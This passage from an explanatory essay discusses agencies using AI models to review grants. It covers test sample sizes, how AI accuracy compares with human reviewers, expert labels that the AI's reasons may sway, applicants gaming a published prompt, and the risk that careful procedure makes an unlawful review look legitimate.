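Agencies can also overdo the testing. The parties in *James v. Cerebras Systems* agreed to a margin of error of two percentage points instead of the more usual five. Twigger points out that this makes the sample about six times as large, roughly 2,400 documents instead of 385. Few grant reviews need that much precision, especially if specialists will read every flagged file.

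Delay can let money keep going to projects that broke the rules. But the procedure doesn't require the agency to finish the whole review before sending a letter, so it can deal with the clearest cases first.

### Human reviewers may be no better

In the same study, the AI found 88% of the relevant documents and the human team found 64%, but the AI also flagged more irrelevant ones. Why should an agency require a model to pass a test its employees might fail?

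The agency should test both the model and its human reviewers. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend measuring human reviewers' errors too, though they admit that lawyers rarely do this. If the model turns out to be more accurate than the reviewers, the agency has good evidence for using it. An official would still need to take responsibility for each cancellation, but the agency could rely on the model for more of the searching.

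The specialists' labels can also be wrong. Redgrave measured everyone against the labels of a single expert, who found 73 relevant documents in a random sample of 1,000. The researchers then showed him the AI's reasons for flagging documents he had rejected. He changed his mind about ten and called six more borderline. Cameron notes that the expert may have missed those ten at first, or the AI's fluent reasons may have wrongly persuaded him. The researchers didn't test whether the AI's reasoning could also lead him to reject documents he had accepted. A second expert who hadn't seen the AI's reasons could have helped to determine whether the ten documents were relevant. For this reason, the museum review uses two specialists who work separately.

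### Gaming the prompt

If an agency publishes its prompt, applicants may write their proposals to suit it. This isn't a problem for a review of existing grants, because the applications are already on file. For new applications, the agency can publish the definition at the start, as funders usually do with their criteria, and release the exact prompt after the decisions.

An agency could also keep its prompt confidential but show it to an inspector general. Similarly, in *James v. Cerebras Systems*, a party may withhold a genuinely proprietary prompt but must log it and let the other side's lawyers see it.

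Reading the full file also makes the review harder to game. A museum can leave the word "construction" out of its summary, but an architect's fee and 40 tons of concrete in its budget would still indicate a building project.

### Careful work for a bad purpose

A more serious objection is that good procedures can make a bad review look respectable. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, quotes ACUS as suggesting that agencies might favor transparency "in the service of legitimizing" their AI systems. ACUS also mentions a better reason, helping outsiders review those systems. But an agency could publish low error rates for a search it had no right to conduct. In the humanities cancellations, more accurate labels would have made the list harder to ridicule but would not have made the cancellations lawful.

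The procedure forces officials to write down the criterion before the review, so that a lawyer or judge can examine it. But they may still write a respectable criterion and pursue a different one. Ascher warns that staff under pressure may steer a model toward the answers their superiors want, and that careful prompting can't prevent this. The legal check should therefore come from someone with the power to stop the review, such as the agency's general counsel, rather than the team that wants the grants cancelled.
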